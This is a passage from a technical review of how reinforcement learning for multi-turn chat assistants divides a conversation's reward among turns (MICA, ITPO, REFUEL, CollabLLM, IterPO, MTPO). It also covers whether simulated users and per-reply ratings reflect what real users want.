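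The researchers then used several reward models to train Meta's Llama 2 and showed its replies to crowdworkers. Workers said they would talk again to the GELI version in 42% of cases, against 28% for the untrained model and 26% for a version trained on facial expressions alone. Training on the nearly flat least-squares rewards alone did worse than no training, at 11%. The evidence for GELI is weaker than it looks, because each version came from a single training run and the workers judged single replies rather than conversations. They also chose the real person's reply from the recording only 17% of the time, so they may have preferred tidy prose to transcribed speech.

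A 2025 successor, *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback*, uses a language model to divide the rating. OpenAI's o3-mini receives the transcript and the final rating, and is prompted to give each of the speaker's utterances a positive, negative or zero share, with the shares adding up to the rating. A small reward model then learns to predict the shares from the text. A second version adds written descriptions of the listener's face, gaze and voice. In one conversation, a speaker asks whether the other person has finished college. Based on the words alone, o3-mini gave the question a neutral or slightly positive share, but it gave a clearly negative share when the listener's reaction was included.

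In the human evaluation, workers said they would talk again to the text-only version in 20% of cases and to the version with descriptions in 21%, compared with 23% for GELI and 16% for the untrained model. The new method thus roughly matches GELI without a hand-written rule for interpreting faces. The paper also reports a squared error of about 25 on the ratings, far below GELI's 177. That would be remarkably accurate for a text-only reward model predicting people's feelings. The figure may instead describe o3-mini's own split, because o3-mini was given the rating and told to match it. The paper acknowledges that small changes in the prompt's wording can change the shares considerably.

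### Credit from changes in the user's state

The 2026 methods mostly train in conversations with a user simulator, which can supply evidence after every turn. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, trained assistants for emotional support. An LLM judge keeps three numbers for the kinds of empathy that the simulated user still needs and updates them after each reply. The distance φ from zero, the square root of the sum of their squares, measures how far she is from feeling supported, and the reward for a reply is the reduction in that distance:

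rₜ = φₜ₋₁ − φₜ.

If the distance to the goal goes from 10 to 8, 9 and then 4, the rewards are 2, −1 and 5. These add up to the total progress of 6, so dividing it among the turns requires no fitting. Rewarding each turn for closeness to the goal, instead of for the change in distance, would penalise the setback at turn 2 again at every later turn. Adding up a MUSIC-trained model's scores would do the same.

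A reply can also help or harm later turns, so MICA computes a return for each turn, which adds the later rewards with a 5% discount per turn:

Gₜ = rₜ + 0.95 rₜ₊₁ + 0.95² rₜ₊₂ + …

Here the returns are 5.6, 3.75 and 5. The reply that caused the setback has a positive return because a recovery followed, while its immediate reward of −1 exposes it. The reverse can happen with a painful question that upsets the user but leads to progress later. MICA therefore mixes the two:

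Aₜ = ½ · (Gₜ − μₜ) / sₜ + ½ · (rₜ − μ) / s.

It compares each return only with those at the same turn in the group's other conversations (μₜ and sₜ), since typical returns change as a conversation goes on. It compares immediate rewards with those from all turns in the group (μ and s). The table shows scores on EMPA, a test with simulated users who need support.

| Model | Untrained | Equal credit | Immediate rewards only | MICA |
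|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 28.2 | 50.3 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 33.7 | 36.9 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 56.8 | 62.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 73.6 | 78.3 | 84.2 |

Equal credit used the same judge and rewards, summed over the conversation, so the gains come from how the methods assign credit, not from extra information. Replacing the judge with either of two other models changed MICA's score by at most 2.7 points.

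Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EIBench*, use a similar signal but keep the final outcome as the main source of credit. Their simulated user has two numbers between 0 and 100, one for negative emotion and one for the relationship with the assistant. The conversation's score depends on where these numbers end up. The reward for a single turn is

rₜ = ½ · (fall in negative emotion) / 100 + ½ · (rise in relationship) / 100,

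and the credit for a turn is

Aₜ = A_k + 15 · (rₜ − r̄),

where A_k is the equal credit for the conversation and r̄ is its average turn reward. Subtracting the average makes the extra terms add up to zero, so they shift credit between turns without changing the total.

Suppose a successful conversation has A_k = 1, and the assistant makes a mistake at turn 2 and repairs it at turn 3. The turn rewards are 0.06, −0.06 and 0.12, which average 0.04, and the credits are 1.3, −0.5 and 2.2. Training then discourages the mistake and reinforces the repair, while the average credit is still 1. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026), which trains user simulators, also divides credit so that the turns' credits average to the conversation's credit.

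On EIBench's scale from −100 to 100, the method raised Qwen3-8B's score from −22.4 to +22.4. Giving every turn equal credit raised it only to −4.9, and adding the turn rewards without subtracting their average raised it to +10.0. Most of the gain remained when DeepSeek-V4-Pro played the user instead of Qwen3-Max, the simulator used in training. In that test, the trained model scored +16.6 and the untrained one −23.7.

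### Credit from the user's next message

Zhao and colleagues take their evidence from what the user does next. Their method, feedback-aware credit assignment, trains customer-service agents against a simulator that writes each user message along with a private label for its purpose. A message that confirms something, closes the conversation or supplies information the agent asked for counts as +1 for the agent's preceding turn. A request for clarification, a challenge or a change of mind counts as −1, and a vague message as 0. The credit for turn t of conversation k is

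Aₜ = A_k + ½ · (fₜ − μₜ) / sₜ,

where fₜ is the label's value and μₜ and sₜ come from the group's other conversations at the same turn. When a whole group succeeds or fails, A_k is zero but the labels can still differ.

The researchers tested the agents on nine task sets from the τ-bench family of customer-service benchmarks. The average share of tasks completed rose by 5.91 points for the model with eight billion parameters, from 34.7% with equal credit to 40.6%, and by 10.22 points for the model with 14 billion, from 42.5% to 52.7%. The next message helps most when it shows whether the last instruction worked. Most of the gain came from the two telecom sets, where the user has to change settings on a phone and reports what happened. Over the other seven sets, the gain averaged 2.7 points for the smaller model and 0.4 for the larger one.

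Zhao and colleagues also ran the smaller model with altered labels. Correct labels gave 39.4% in this single run and equal credit 34.7%. Shifting each label by one turn gave 33.9%, random labels 32.7%, and reversed labels 15.1%. The gain therefore depends on crediting the right turn, and varying the credit between turns is not enough.

### Credit learned from outcomes alone

Implicit turn-wise policy optimisation (ITPO), from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, needs no reaction from the user. It trains a second language model, π_φ, which starts as a copy of the policy, and compares it with a fixed reference model π_ref. The evidence for turn t is the sum over the reply's tokens of

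β · log( π_φ(token) / π_ref(token) ),

where β is a scaling constant. Call this sum gₜ. The predicted chance of a good outcome is σ(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T), and training adjusts π_φ until the predictions match the actual outcomes. Turns with wording typical of successful conversations then get a high g. In the normalised version, a softmax divides the score R:

credit for turn t = R · exp(gₜ/η) / Σ exp(gⱼ/η).

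With g = (1, −1, 2), η = 1 and R = 1, the turns get 0.26, 0.04 and 0.71. A very large η gives every turn the same share, and a very small one gives the whole score to a single turn. Shares of a non-negative score are never negative, and a score of 0 gives every turn 0, so this version cannot show which turn caused a complete failure.

Wang and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter policy on three tasks with a simulated user. The table shows results with GRPO. The writing score measures word overlap with a target document.

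| How the score is divided | Maths tutoring | Document writing | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 25.8 | 25.0 | 25.5 |
| Equal credit | 26.4 | 39.3 | 66.4 |
| Random shares | 26.6 | 38.5 | 62.0 |
| Shares from an LLM judge | 30.6 | 42.5 | 63.1 |
| Normalised ITPO | 31.1 | 42.8 | 71.7 |

ITPO clearly beats the judge only on medical advice. Wang and colleagues chose Qwen2.5-14B as the judge because stronger models would have been too slow and expensive during training. Three experts picked the best and worst turn in each of 32 conversations. ITPO's rewards agreed with 47 of the 64 picks and the normalised version's agreed with 48, while random choice would agree with about 16. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a much stronger judge, agreed with 58. A developer who could afford such a judge might divide credit among turns better with it than with ITPO, but Wang and colleagues did not train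 a policy that way.

### Do scores add up across turns?

Least-squares fitting and ITPO both assume that the turns' contributions add up, although ITPO adds them inside the sigmoid. This assumption fails if one error can ruin a conversation. Suppose four good turns score 8, but any error, such as recommending lilies to the cat owner, brings the score to 0. Four-turn conversations with no errors, one error and two errors then score 8, 0 and 0. The best fit is k = 1.67 per good turn and e = −2.33 per error, which predicts 6.7, 2.7 and −1.3. The fit gives every error the same value, although the first error lowers the score by 8 and the second doesn't change it.

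*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) relaxes the assumption by letting each reward depend on a hidden state that builds up over time and can represent the order of events or the rater's mood. GELI's rewards can also depend on the past, since they take the history as input. But once rewards can depend on the whole history, some split always fits. For example, a reward model that can detect the end of a conversation could give the last turn the full score and every earlier turn 0. Although fixed values per kind of turn can be wrong, letting values depend on the history leaves more than one possible split, so the choice between them has to come from other evidence or from the network's biases.

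Human ratings only roughly support treating a conversation's score as the sum of its turns' scores. In *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022), 96% of relevant replies belonged to satisfactory conversations, but so did 43% of irrelevant ones. A conversation can apparently be satisfactory despite some bad turns. *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation* (2021) found that the average of turn ratings tracked the conversation ratings of outside readers reasonably well, but not those of the users themselves. Outside readers can reread the text, while users may have forgotten much of it. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) reports that later turns tend to weigh more in people's final ratings, so a plain sum would give the early turns too much credit.

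### Does the next message reflect the last reply?

Labelling a reply by the user's next message can reward a mistake more than its correction. In the museum example, the traveller follows the wrong answer at turn 2 by asking for a Monday plan, which looks like progress. After the correction at turn 3, she may ask why the assistant told her something else, which counts as a challenge. Equal credit would at least treat the two replies alike. A change of mind causes a similar problem. If she raises her budget to 1,000 euros, the previous reply gets −1 for something it did not cause. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that such changes may have nothing to do with the agent.

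Real users' messages are also harder to interpret than a simulator's private labels. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, annotated 109 real conversations and had GPT-4o-mini search them for feedback. It found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged were correct. The human annotators agreed with each other much better, so a stronger model would probably do better. Working out what the feedback refers to is a harder problem. Users in these data tended to praise the assistant when it complied with an inappropriate request, and the prompts that drew praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. Crediting the assistant's turns for such praise would teach a policy to comply with inappropriate requests.

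Many messages don't clearly show whether the user was satisfied. *WildReward* (2026), which builds reward-model data from real conversations, sorts users' next messages into five levels of satisfaction, including one for ambiguous cases. It recovers about 12,000 of the ambiguous messages by looking for praise on the same topic within two turns, and discards the rest.

Users' reactions can still contain information that a model lacks. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), researchers deliberately damaged replies and asked models to improve them. Models repaired 9 to 32 percentage points more of the faults when they received feedback explaining the fix than when they received none. Feedback that only indicated something was wrong added 3 to 10 points. This supports using even vague complaints as evidence, but it offers little evidence about silence or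 politeness.

A user who gives up may still thank the assistant, so politeness can hide a failure. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) proposes learning instead from actions such as purchases, edits, returns and cancellations. An action can also reveal, after a delay, a fault that the user could not see during the conversation. For the traveller, the useful signal might be a museum booking cancelled on Monday morning. If she rated the conversation on Sunday, ITPO and least-squares fitting would also miss the error, because the score they divide would not reflect it.

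### Does a simulated user behave like a real one?

MICA, EIBench, feedback-aware credit and ITPO all train with simulated users. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in τ-bench and compared them with 31 simulators. On a 0–100 scale of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while one group of people compared with another scored 92.7. The simulators were too cooperative, and when the agent made a mistake they tended to change course without objecting. This is a particular problem for feedback-aware credit, which gives a mistake a negative label only if the user objects.

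*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that τ-bench's simulated user cannot abandon the goal, so the strongest sign of dissatisfaction never appears. Simulated users can also object to errors that real users would miss. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites earlier findings that simulated participants answer questions more accurately than people do. A simulator that knew the museum's hours might object at turn 2, where a real traveller would believe the assistant. The reward model would then learn to locate an error from a reaction that real users seldom give.

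Zhu and colleagues compared their simulator with people, who talked to pairs of assistants and chose the better one more than 4,000 times. The simulator's ranking of 14 models correlated at 0.82 with the human ranking. Much of that agreement comes from the gap between strong and weak models. Among the nine models the simulator ranked highest, leaving out its own, the correlation calculated from the published rankings is only about 0.35. The simulator's judgments are therefore more reliable as evidence that training improved a weak eight-billion-parameter model than as a way to tell good assistants apart.

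The comparison is also made at the level of whole conversations, while the method relies on changes in the simulated user's state after each turn. A simulator could get the final state about right and still attach the changes to the wrong replies. Checking this would require real users to report how they feel after every reply and at the end.

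## Can a reply be scored by the conversation it leads to?

Dividing up the score of one finished conversation doesn't show how the conversation would have gone after a different reply. With a language model, a developer can test this by copying the history up to some turn, having the policy write two replies, running both conversations to the end, and comparing their scores. Averaging the scores over enough continuations of each reply gives that reply's value, Q.

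### One history, several continuations

Suppose the traveller asks for her Monday plan without having said whether the 800 euros must also cover her train fare. A direct answer assumes it doesn't and plans a full day, while a clarifying question asks her first. A rater who sees only the two replies would probably prefer the plan, because the question gives her nothing she can use yet. But if the conversation is continued three separate times from each reply, the scores out of 10 might look like this (the numbers are invented).

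| Reply | Next-turn reward | Scores of three continuations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7 | 7, 5, 6 | 6 |
| Clarifying question | 4 | 8, 9, 7 | 8 |

The question costs her a turn, but the plan that follows fits her budget. The direct answer often needs repairing later.

Running one continuation per reply would take a third as much computation. Of the nine ways to pair a score for the direct answer with a score for the question, eight put the question ahead and one is a tie at 7. But three scores per reply understate the possible spread. If the scores follow normal curves with the observed averages and a standard deviation of 1, a single pair puts the direct answer ahead about 8% of the time, and averages of three do so less than 1% of the time. A single pair is a poorer guide to the size of the lead, which ranges from 0 to 4 over the nine pairings and averages 2.

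### Why the difference in scores estimates value

Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, built a training method called REFUEL on such pairs. Let a and a′ be two replies to history h, and let R and R′ be the scores of the conversations that follow. By definition, Q(h, a) is the average of R over all the ways the conversation could continue, and Q(h, a′) is the average of R′. The average of a difference is the difference of the averages, so

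E[ R − R′ | h, a, a′ ] = Q(h, a) − Q(h, a′).

Under certain conditions, R − R′ is an unbiased estimate. One pair can be far off, but the errors average out over many pairs.

- Both conversations start from the same history. A developer can feed a language model the same transcript twice, but a real user can't forget the first reply.
- The current policy writes all the later replies. If another model writes them, the difference estimates the value of a reply that the other model follows up.
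- The same kind of user answers in both conversations.
- The scores of the two finished conversations are comparable. A constant that depends only on the shared history cancels, but one that depends on what came after the split does not. Gao and colleagues use existing reward models to score the conversations, so they rely on those models for this.

REFUEL then turns the difference into a change in the policy. The ideal next policy, for a step size η, is

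π_new(a | h) = π(a | h) · exp( η Q(h, a) ) / Z(h),

where Z(h) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Write ℓ(a) for ln( π_new(a | h) / π(a | h) ). Taking logarithms gives ℓ(a) = η Q(h, a) − ln Z(h). The same equation holds for a′, and subtracting one from the other removes Z(h), much as a history-dependent constant cancels within a pair:

( ℓ(a) − ℓ(a′) ) / η = Q(h, a) − Q(h, a′).

The right-hand side is unknown, so REFUEL puts R − R′ in its place and minimises the squared gap:

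E[ ( ( ℓ(a) − ℓ(a′) ) / η − ( R − R′ ) )² ].

A least-squares fit to noisy targets predicts their average, so one continuation per reply is enough if there are many pairs. In the example, the average lead of 2 multiplies the odds of asking the question by e² ≈ 7.4 at η = 1, so a policy that asked it 10% of the time would then ask it 45% of the time. Other methods train a second large model to estimate values, which takes much more memory.

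Gao and colleagues also prove a guarantee. If the fit is accurate on average over the conversations the policy meets, then after T rounds at least one of the policies falls short of a comparison policy by no more than an amount of the order of

H · √(1/T) + H · √(C · ε),

where H is the number of turns and ε the error of the fit. C is large if the comparison policy often does things that the trained policy rarely does. The guarantee therefore says nothing about strategies that the policy never tries. If it never asks clarifying questions, no pair will contain one.

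### What the REFUEL experiments separate

In the main experiment, an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model talked to Llama-3.1-70B, which played the user, for up to five turns. GPT-4 then compared the conversations with those of the untrained model on 500 test prompts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each variant of the method won, which shows the effects of training on the policy's own histories and of looking ahead.

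| Histories in training | What training scores | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Average of five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a dataset | Last reply only | 60.0 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| From a dataset | Any reply, by its continuation | 58.3 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| The policy's own | Last reply only | 55.2 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| The policy's own (REFUEL, second round) | Any reply, by its continuation | 55.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |

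Each change adds nearly three points to the average, and both together add about five. With 500 comparisons, chance can move a single win rate by about four points either way, so the clearest result is the ten-point gain at turn 5. Most of that gain comes from training on the policy's own histories. With that training in place, looking ahead adds just under five points at turns 3 and 4 and less than one at turn 5, where no later turns remain.

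The simulated user in this experiment had no goal. It was prompted to pretend to be the user and state the question it would ask next. A clarifying question helps when the user knows something the assistant doesn't, and this user knew nothing beyond the transcript. In another experiment, the user's messages came from a dataset and stayed the same whatever the assistant wrote. REFUEL still won 82.8% of comparisons on Anthropic's 2022 data, against 78.6% to 80.2% for the three closest variants. That gain can't come from drawing information out of the user, so the policy probably learned to build on its own earlier replies.

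### CollabLLM: looking two turns ahead

Wu and colleagues give their simulated user a goal. GPT-4o-mini plays someone who wants a particular article, program or solution, and its prompt tells it to start with vague requests, make occasional mistakes and stay in character. The multiturn-aware reward of reply a, given history h and goal g, is

MR(a | h, g) = E[ R(h, a, f | g) ],

where f is the rest of the conversation and R is their conversation score, which combines task success, engagement and a penalty for length. This is the value Q with two shortcuts. The simulation stops after two more turns, and an average of three simulations stands in for the expectation.

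One of their cases matches the invented example. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model writes one immediately, converting everything to lower case and dropping common words without asking. The trained model asks which tool and settings the user wants. The program scored higher on immediate helpfulness. Both replies scored zero on task success, because the program was wrong and the question contained no program. The question scored much higher when the replies were rated by what happened two or three turns later.

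Wu and colleagues used the reward to train Llama-3.1-8B. They report an average relative gain of 18.5% in task performance over the same model with a prompt that encourages questions. On maths problems, for example, the share solved rose from 12.5% to 16.5%.

The trained model also asked more questions in general. On a separate test of ambiguous questions, it asked for clarification 53% of the time, up from 16%. On questions that were already clear, it gave a direct answer 72% of the time, down from 90%.

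With only three simulations per reply, scores also depend heavily on chance. Wu and colleagues sampled several replies at each turn and labelled the high scorers "chosen" and the low scorers "rejected". For coding, the chosen replies averaged 0.49 and the rejected ones 0.21. If two replies were equally good, each leading to a working program in 30% of continuations, the higher of their two three-simulation averages would still exceed the lower by 0.28 on average. It isn't possible to tell from the published figures how much of the real gap is due to chance, but it could be measured by running new simulations for the same replies.

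The strongest evidence for the method comes from a study with 201 crowdworkers, who each wrote a document with one of three assistants over at least eight turns. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original, and people finished 10.4% faster. Some complained that it asked for information they had already given.

### Learning value from logged conversations

Jiang and colleagues' method, IterPO (Iterative PPO in an earlier version), learns Q from past conversations, without simulating continuations during training.

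1. The developer deploys the policy and logs complete conversations with their outcomes, such as a sale or a resolved complaint.
2. Each reply gets a label based on what followed. If the only reward R arrives at the end, k turns after the reply's own turn, the label is γᵏ · R, where γ is a discount such as 0.9.
3. A reward model learns to predict the label from the history and the reply. Its output estimates Q.
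4. Ordinary single-turn reinforcement learning trains the policy, with this estimate as the reward. The policy writes one reply to a logged history and gets a score at once.
5. The developer deploys the new policy and starts again.

A theorem explains why single-turn training is enough. Let Q be a reply's expected score if the old policy finishes the conversation. If the new policy's replies have at least as high a Q on average as the old policy's after every history, then replacing the old policy at every turn can't lower the expected score. The expected score can't fall when the new policy writes only the first reply. Having it write the second reply too doesn't change the conversation up to that point, so the expected score again can't fall. The same argument applies to each later turn.

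The theorem assumes an exact Q, but a learned Q is reliable only for replies like those in the logs. Jiang and colleagues suggest logging more varied replies, for instance by prompting the model to vary its tone and length. But then the logs no longer come from the policy the method is meant to evaluate, and the labels need correcting. Each logged history also has only one reply. Some users would have agreed whatever the assistant wrote, and a network can predict outcomes quite well by recognising these users while learning little about which reply is better.

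Jiang and colleagues tested the method on six negotiation games, with 400 conversations in each of four rounds. The table shows the discounted score on new scenarios for the untrained policy, single-turn training without credit for later turns, and IterPO.

| Game | Untrained | No credit for later turns | IterPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price haggling | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Splitting a sum of money | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
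| Dividing books, hats and balls | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Dividing camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Job offer | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Five-issue project | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

IterPO scored highest of the methods tested in every game except the one about camping supplies. Credit for later turns helped most when the parties bargained over several things at once, and it added almost nothing when they haggled over a single price. The discount rewards quick agreements, but the final deals also improved in all six games.

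The method's main attraction is that it could learn from logs of real users. The experiments don't test that, because a copy of Qwen2.5-7B played the other party both when the researchers collected the logs and when they tested the result.

### Comparing two whole conversations

A developer can also ask which of two whole conversations is better instead of using a numerical score. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) argues that comparing single replies gives misleading labels when a reply's worth depends on later turns. A rater who compares a direct answer with a clarifying question can't tell which is better without seeing what the user says next and how the assistant responds. In the paper's setting, the two conversations share only the opening, and the rater sees both to the end.

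Their algorithm, MTPO, doesn't assume that preferences come from a score. If people prefer conversation A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce all three preferences. MTPO looks instead for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, which game theory calls a Nash equilibrium. In each round the policy competes against itself:

π_next(a | h) ∝ μ(a | h)^(αη) · π(a | h)^(1−αη) · exp( η Q(h, a) ),

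where μ is a fixed reference model, η is the step size and α sets how strongly training holds the policy near μ. Here Q is the chance that a conversation continuing with reply a beats one that the policy conducts from the beginning, minus a penalty for drifting from μ.

Shani and colleagues prove that the policy converges to the equilibrium, and that its distance from the equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as 1/t, where t is the number of rounds. The proof covers the tabular case, in which the algorithm stores a separate probability for every reply to every possible history and has the exact values of Q. No language model meets these conditions, so only the experiments support using MTPO on real dialogue.

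Those experiments used small T5 models, with 770 million and three billion parameters. One model taught a topic to a simulated student, and Google's Gemini Ultra supplied the preferences and judged the results. On the larger model, standard RLHF on whole-conversation preferences beat RLHF on single-reply preferences in 82% of comparisons, and a variant of MTPO beat single-reply RLHF in about 95%. On the smaller model, the figures were 55% and 72%.

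Shani and colleagues tested the branching idea in one of their baselines. They labelled pairs of replies by continuing both conversations to the end and comparing the results. A policy trained on these labels won 48.5% of comparisons against one trained on a judge's guesses at each reply's effect. They suggest that such labels go out of date as the policy changes, which fits REFUEL's requirement that the current policy write the continuations.

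### What the continuations cost

With CollabLLM's settings, comparing two replies requires three simulated continuations of each, and each continuation lasts two turns, with one message per speaker in each turn. That makes 24 generated messages, plus a score for each of the six conversations. REFUEL simulates one continuation per reply but runs it to the end of the conversation.

Longer conversations also make each comparison noisier. Suppose each remaining turn randomly moves the final score up or down by one point, and one reply is truly two points better. Comparing one continuation of each reply then ranks them wrongly about 8% of the time with one turn left, 24% with four, and 32% with nine. To reduce the error with nine turns left to 8%, the developer needs nine continuations per reply, each nine times as long, or 81 times as much simulated dialogue as with one turn left. Real scores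 have upper and lower limits, so the noise can't keep growing like this, but it still increases with length. Stopping after two turns, as Wu and colleagues do, reduces both the noise and the amount of simulated dialogue, but misses effects that take longer to appear, such as the user finding a museum closed on Monday.

Developers can wait for simulated conversations during training, but simulation is too slow when a user is waiting for an answer. *Broaden Your Scope! Efficient Multi-Turn Conversation Planning for LLMs Using Semantic Space* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) cites a system that needed 740 seconds of search per turn to plan well. The paper's alternative represents a conversation as a point in a space of meanings, learns from recorded dialogues how that point tends to move after a reply, and searches over these movements without generating any text. It plans about 70 times faster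 than simulating the dialogue with a language model.

### Do the gains carry over to real users?

More simulations reduce noise, but they can't correct a simulator that behaves differently from real users. In the example, the simulated traveller always answers the clarifying question, so the question's value is 8. Suppose that some real travellers leave when they get a question instead of a plan, and that those conversations score 2. If a share p of them leave, the question's value is 8 − 6p, which is below the direct answer's 6 when more than a third leave. The developer couldn't discover this by running more continuations with a simulated traveller that never leaves.

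In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether such gains carry over. They trained copies of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model against different simulated users and kept everything else the same, including the judges that scored each whole conversation. One simulator was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model prompted to play a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on messages that real people had sent to chatbots.

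Training with the prompted simulator raised the assistant's score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. Suh and colleagues then had 283 people compare pairs of assistants on writing tasks, with at least 90 people for each pair. People preferred this assistant to the untrained one only 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the untrained one 58.1% of the time.

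Making the prompted simulator more realistic helped a little. The table shows how often AI judges preferred each trained assistant to the untrained one on WildBench, a test built from real users' requests.

| Simulated user in training | Win rate against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|
| Prompted, 14 billion parameters | 55.4% |
| Prompted, with real opening messages and varied personas | 61.3% |
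| The same, with a newer 32-billion-parameter model | 63.3% |
| Fine-tuned on real users, 14 billion parameters | 68.4% |
| Fine-tuned on real users, 32 billion parameters | 75.0% |

A developer can detect part of the problem without recruiting people by testing the assistant with a simulator it wasn't trained with. The assistant that scored 88.5 with the simulator used in its training scored 72.9 with the fine-tuned simulator. With that fine-tuned simulator, the untrained assistant scored 60.9 and the assistant trained with it scored 82.5. The gap between assistants trained with prompted and fine-tuned simulators also widened at later turns.

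These results seem to conflict with CollabLLM's human study, where people did like the assistant trained with a prompted simulator, but the two studies measured different things. In CollabLLM's study, each participant worked with one assistant and rated the experience. Suh and colleagues showed participants replies from two assistants side by side and had them pick one at every turn. Both assistants then continued from the chosen reply, so an assistant got little credit for asking a question that helped two turns later. This could hide some of the benefit of looking ahead, though the procedure did detect the improvement from the fine-tuned simulator. The training also differed, because Suh and colleagues scored finished conversations without branching. No study here compares the simulators using the branching method and then tests the results on real users.

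In customer service tasks, Zhou and colleagues found that people playing the customer often gave only part of the information, while simulators tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers up front. An assistant has less to ask these simulators, so training with them would undervalue clarifying questions. The same assistant completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. A prompt written to correct the known differences made one simulator less like people overall, lowering its similarity score from 70.9 to 64.6.

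Fine-tuning does not reliably solve the problem in this setting either. All four specialised simulators that Zhou and colleagues tested scored below the best general models, and one sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. The researchers blame weak instruction-following, which matters more when the user has a detailed task to complete than in open-ended chat.

The error also varies by user group and task. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) studied people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users made assistants look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so a policy trained on simulated continuations would probably serve those speakers worst.

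Simulators rank assistants better on narrow tasks. *MirrorBench* (2026) cites an earlier study in which simulators with user profiles ranked assistants much as people did in maths tutoring and document writing. CollabLLM's human study also used document writing, which may help explain why its gains carried over to people. For customer service, Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the assistants' ranking holds.

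## Do ratings of single replies or of whole conversations better capture what users want?

Simulated users only approximate real ones, so developers eventually need ratings from people. People can rate each reply or the whole conversation, and the two kinds of rating don't always favour the same assistant. They are hard to compare fairly because studies that vary how much text raters judge usually vary other things too, such as whether raters took part in the conversation or only read it, and how much of it they saw. Hardly any raters know how things turned out for the user afterwards.

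### What each kind of label is good for

A turn-level label shows which reply is at fault. For a conversation with six replies, six yes-or-no labels can distinguish 64 patterns of good and bad replies, while a five-star rating of the whole conversation has only five possible values. Turn-level labels are also more plentiful. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, crowdworkers chatted with a chatbot, judged each of its replies and then rated the whole conversation. About four and a half hours of work per chatbot produced an average of 411 ratings of replies and 68 of conversations.

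Any one of those labels can still be unreliable. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five annotators labelled each turn independently, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the turns. That is roughly the rate expected if each annotator had a 76% chance of giving the most common answer, since 0.76⁵ is about 0.25. A developer who buys one label per reply will therefore get a fair number of labels that most annotators would disagree with.

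Conversation-level labels can capture faults that no single reply contains. Suppose an assistant ends every reply by offering to book a hotel. The first offer is helpful, but by the eighth it is irritating. A rater comparing two replies to the same conversation history could object to the eighth offer, but if both replies contain it, choosing between them can't penalise it. The same is true of a contradiction that both replies repeat. A rater comparing two whole conversations can prefer the assistant that made the offer once. The rater can also judge whether the user got what they came for, which good answers to each question don't guarantee.

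### Five ways of rating the same chatbots

*Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* compared five rating methods in 2022, using chatbots far weaker than today's assistants. Each conversation included six chatbot replies.

- **Replies side by side:** a worker chats and picks the better of two chatbots' replies at every turn, as in Anthropic's data collection.
- **Conversations side by side:** a worker reads two finished conversations that other workers had with two chatbots, and picks the better chatbot.
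- **Self-chats side by side:** the same, but each chatbot talked to itself.
- **Replies one by one:** a worker chats with a single chatbot and judges each reply.
- **Final rating:** the same worker rates the whole conversation from 1 to 5 when it ends.

The researchers expected the 2.7-billion-parameter version of Facebook's chatbot BlenderBot to win all three match-ups. The first opponent was the same model without a minimum reply length, so its replies were shorter. The second was a much smaller version, and the third was a 2.7-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit posts but not on dialogue. The table shows how often, in percent, each method favoured the expected winner on overall preference.

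| Opponent | Replies side by side | Conversations side by side | Self-chats side by side | Replies one by one | Final rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter replies | 74 | 77 | 82 | 55 | 58 |
| Smaller model | 49 | 56 | 55 | 59 | 60 |
| No dialogue training | 93 | 70 | 66 | 64 | 71 |

Turn-by-turn comparisons favoured the dialogue-trained chatbot in 93% of conversations, while whole-conversation comparisons favoured it in 70%. Part of that gap comes from how the turn-by-turn figure was counted. It leaves out the first reply and awards each conversation to the chatbot that won more of the remaining five turns. The dialogue-trained chatbot won 82% of the individual comparisons over those five turns. If the five choices were independent, a majority vote would turn 82% into 96%, so the rise from 82% to 93% comes mostly from combining five judgements.

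Another difference is that the raters who compared replies were in the middle of a conversation, while those who compared whole conversations were reading other people's. The researchers suspect that a nonsensical reply is obvious to the person who just asked the question but easier to miss in a transcript.

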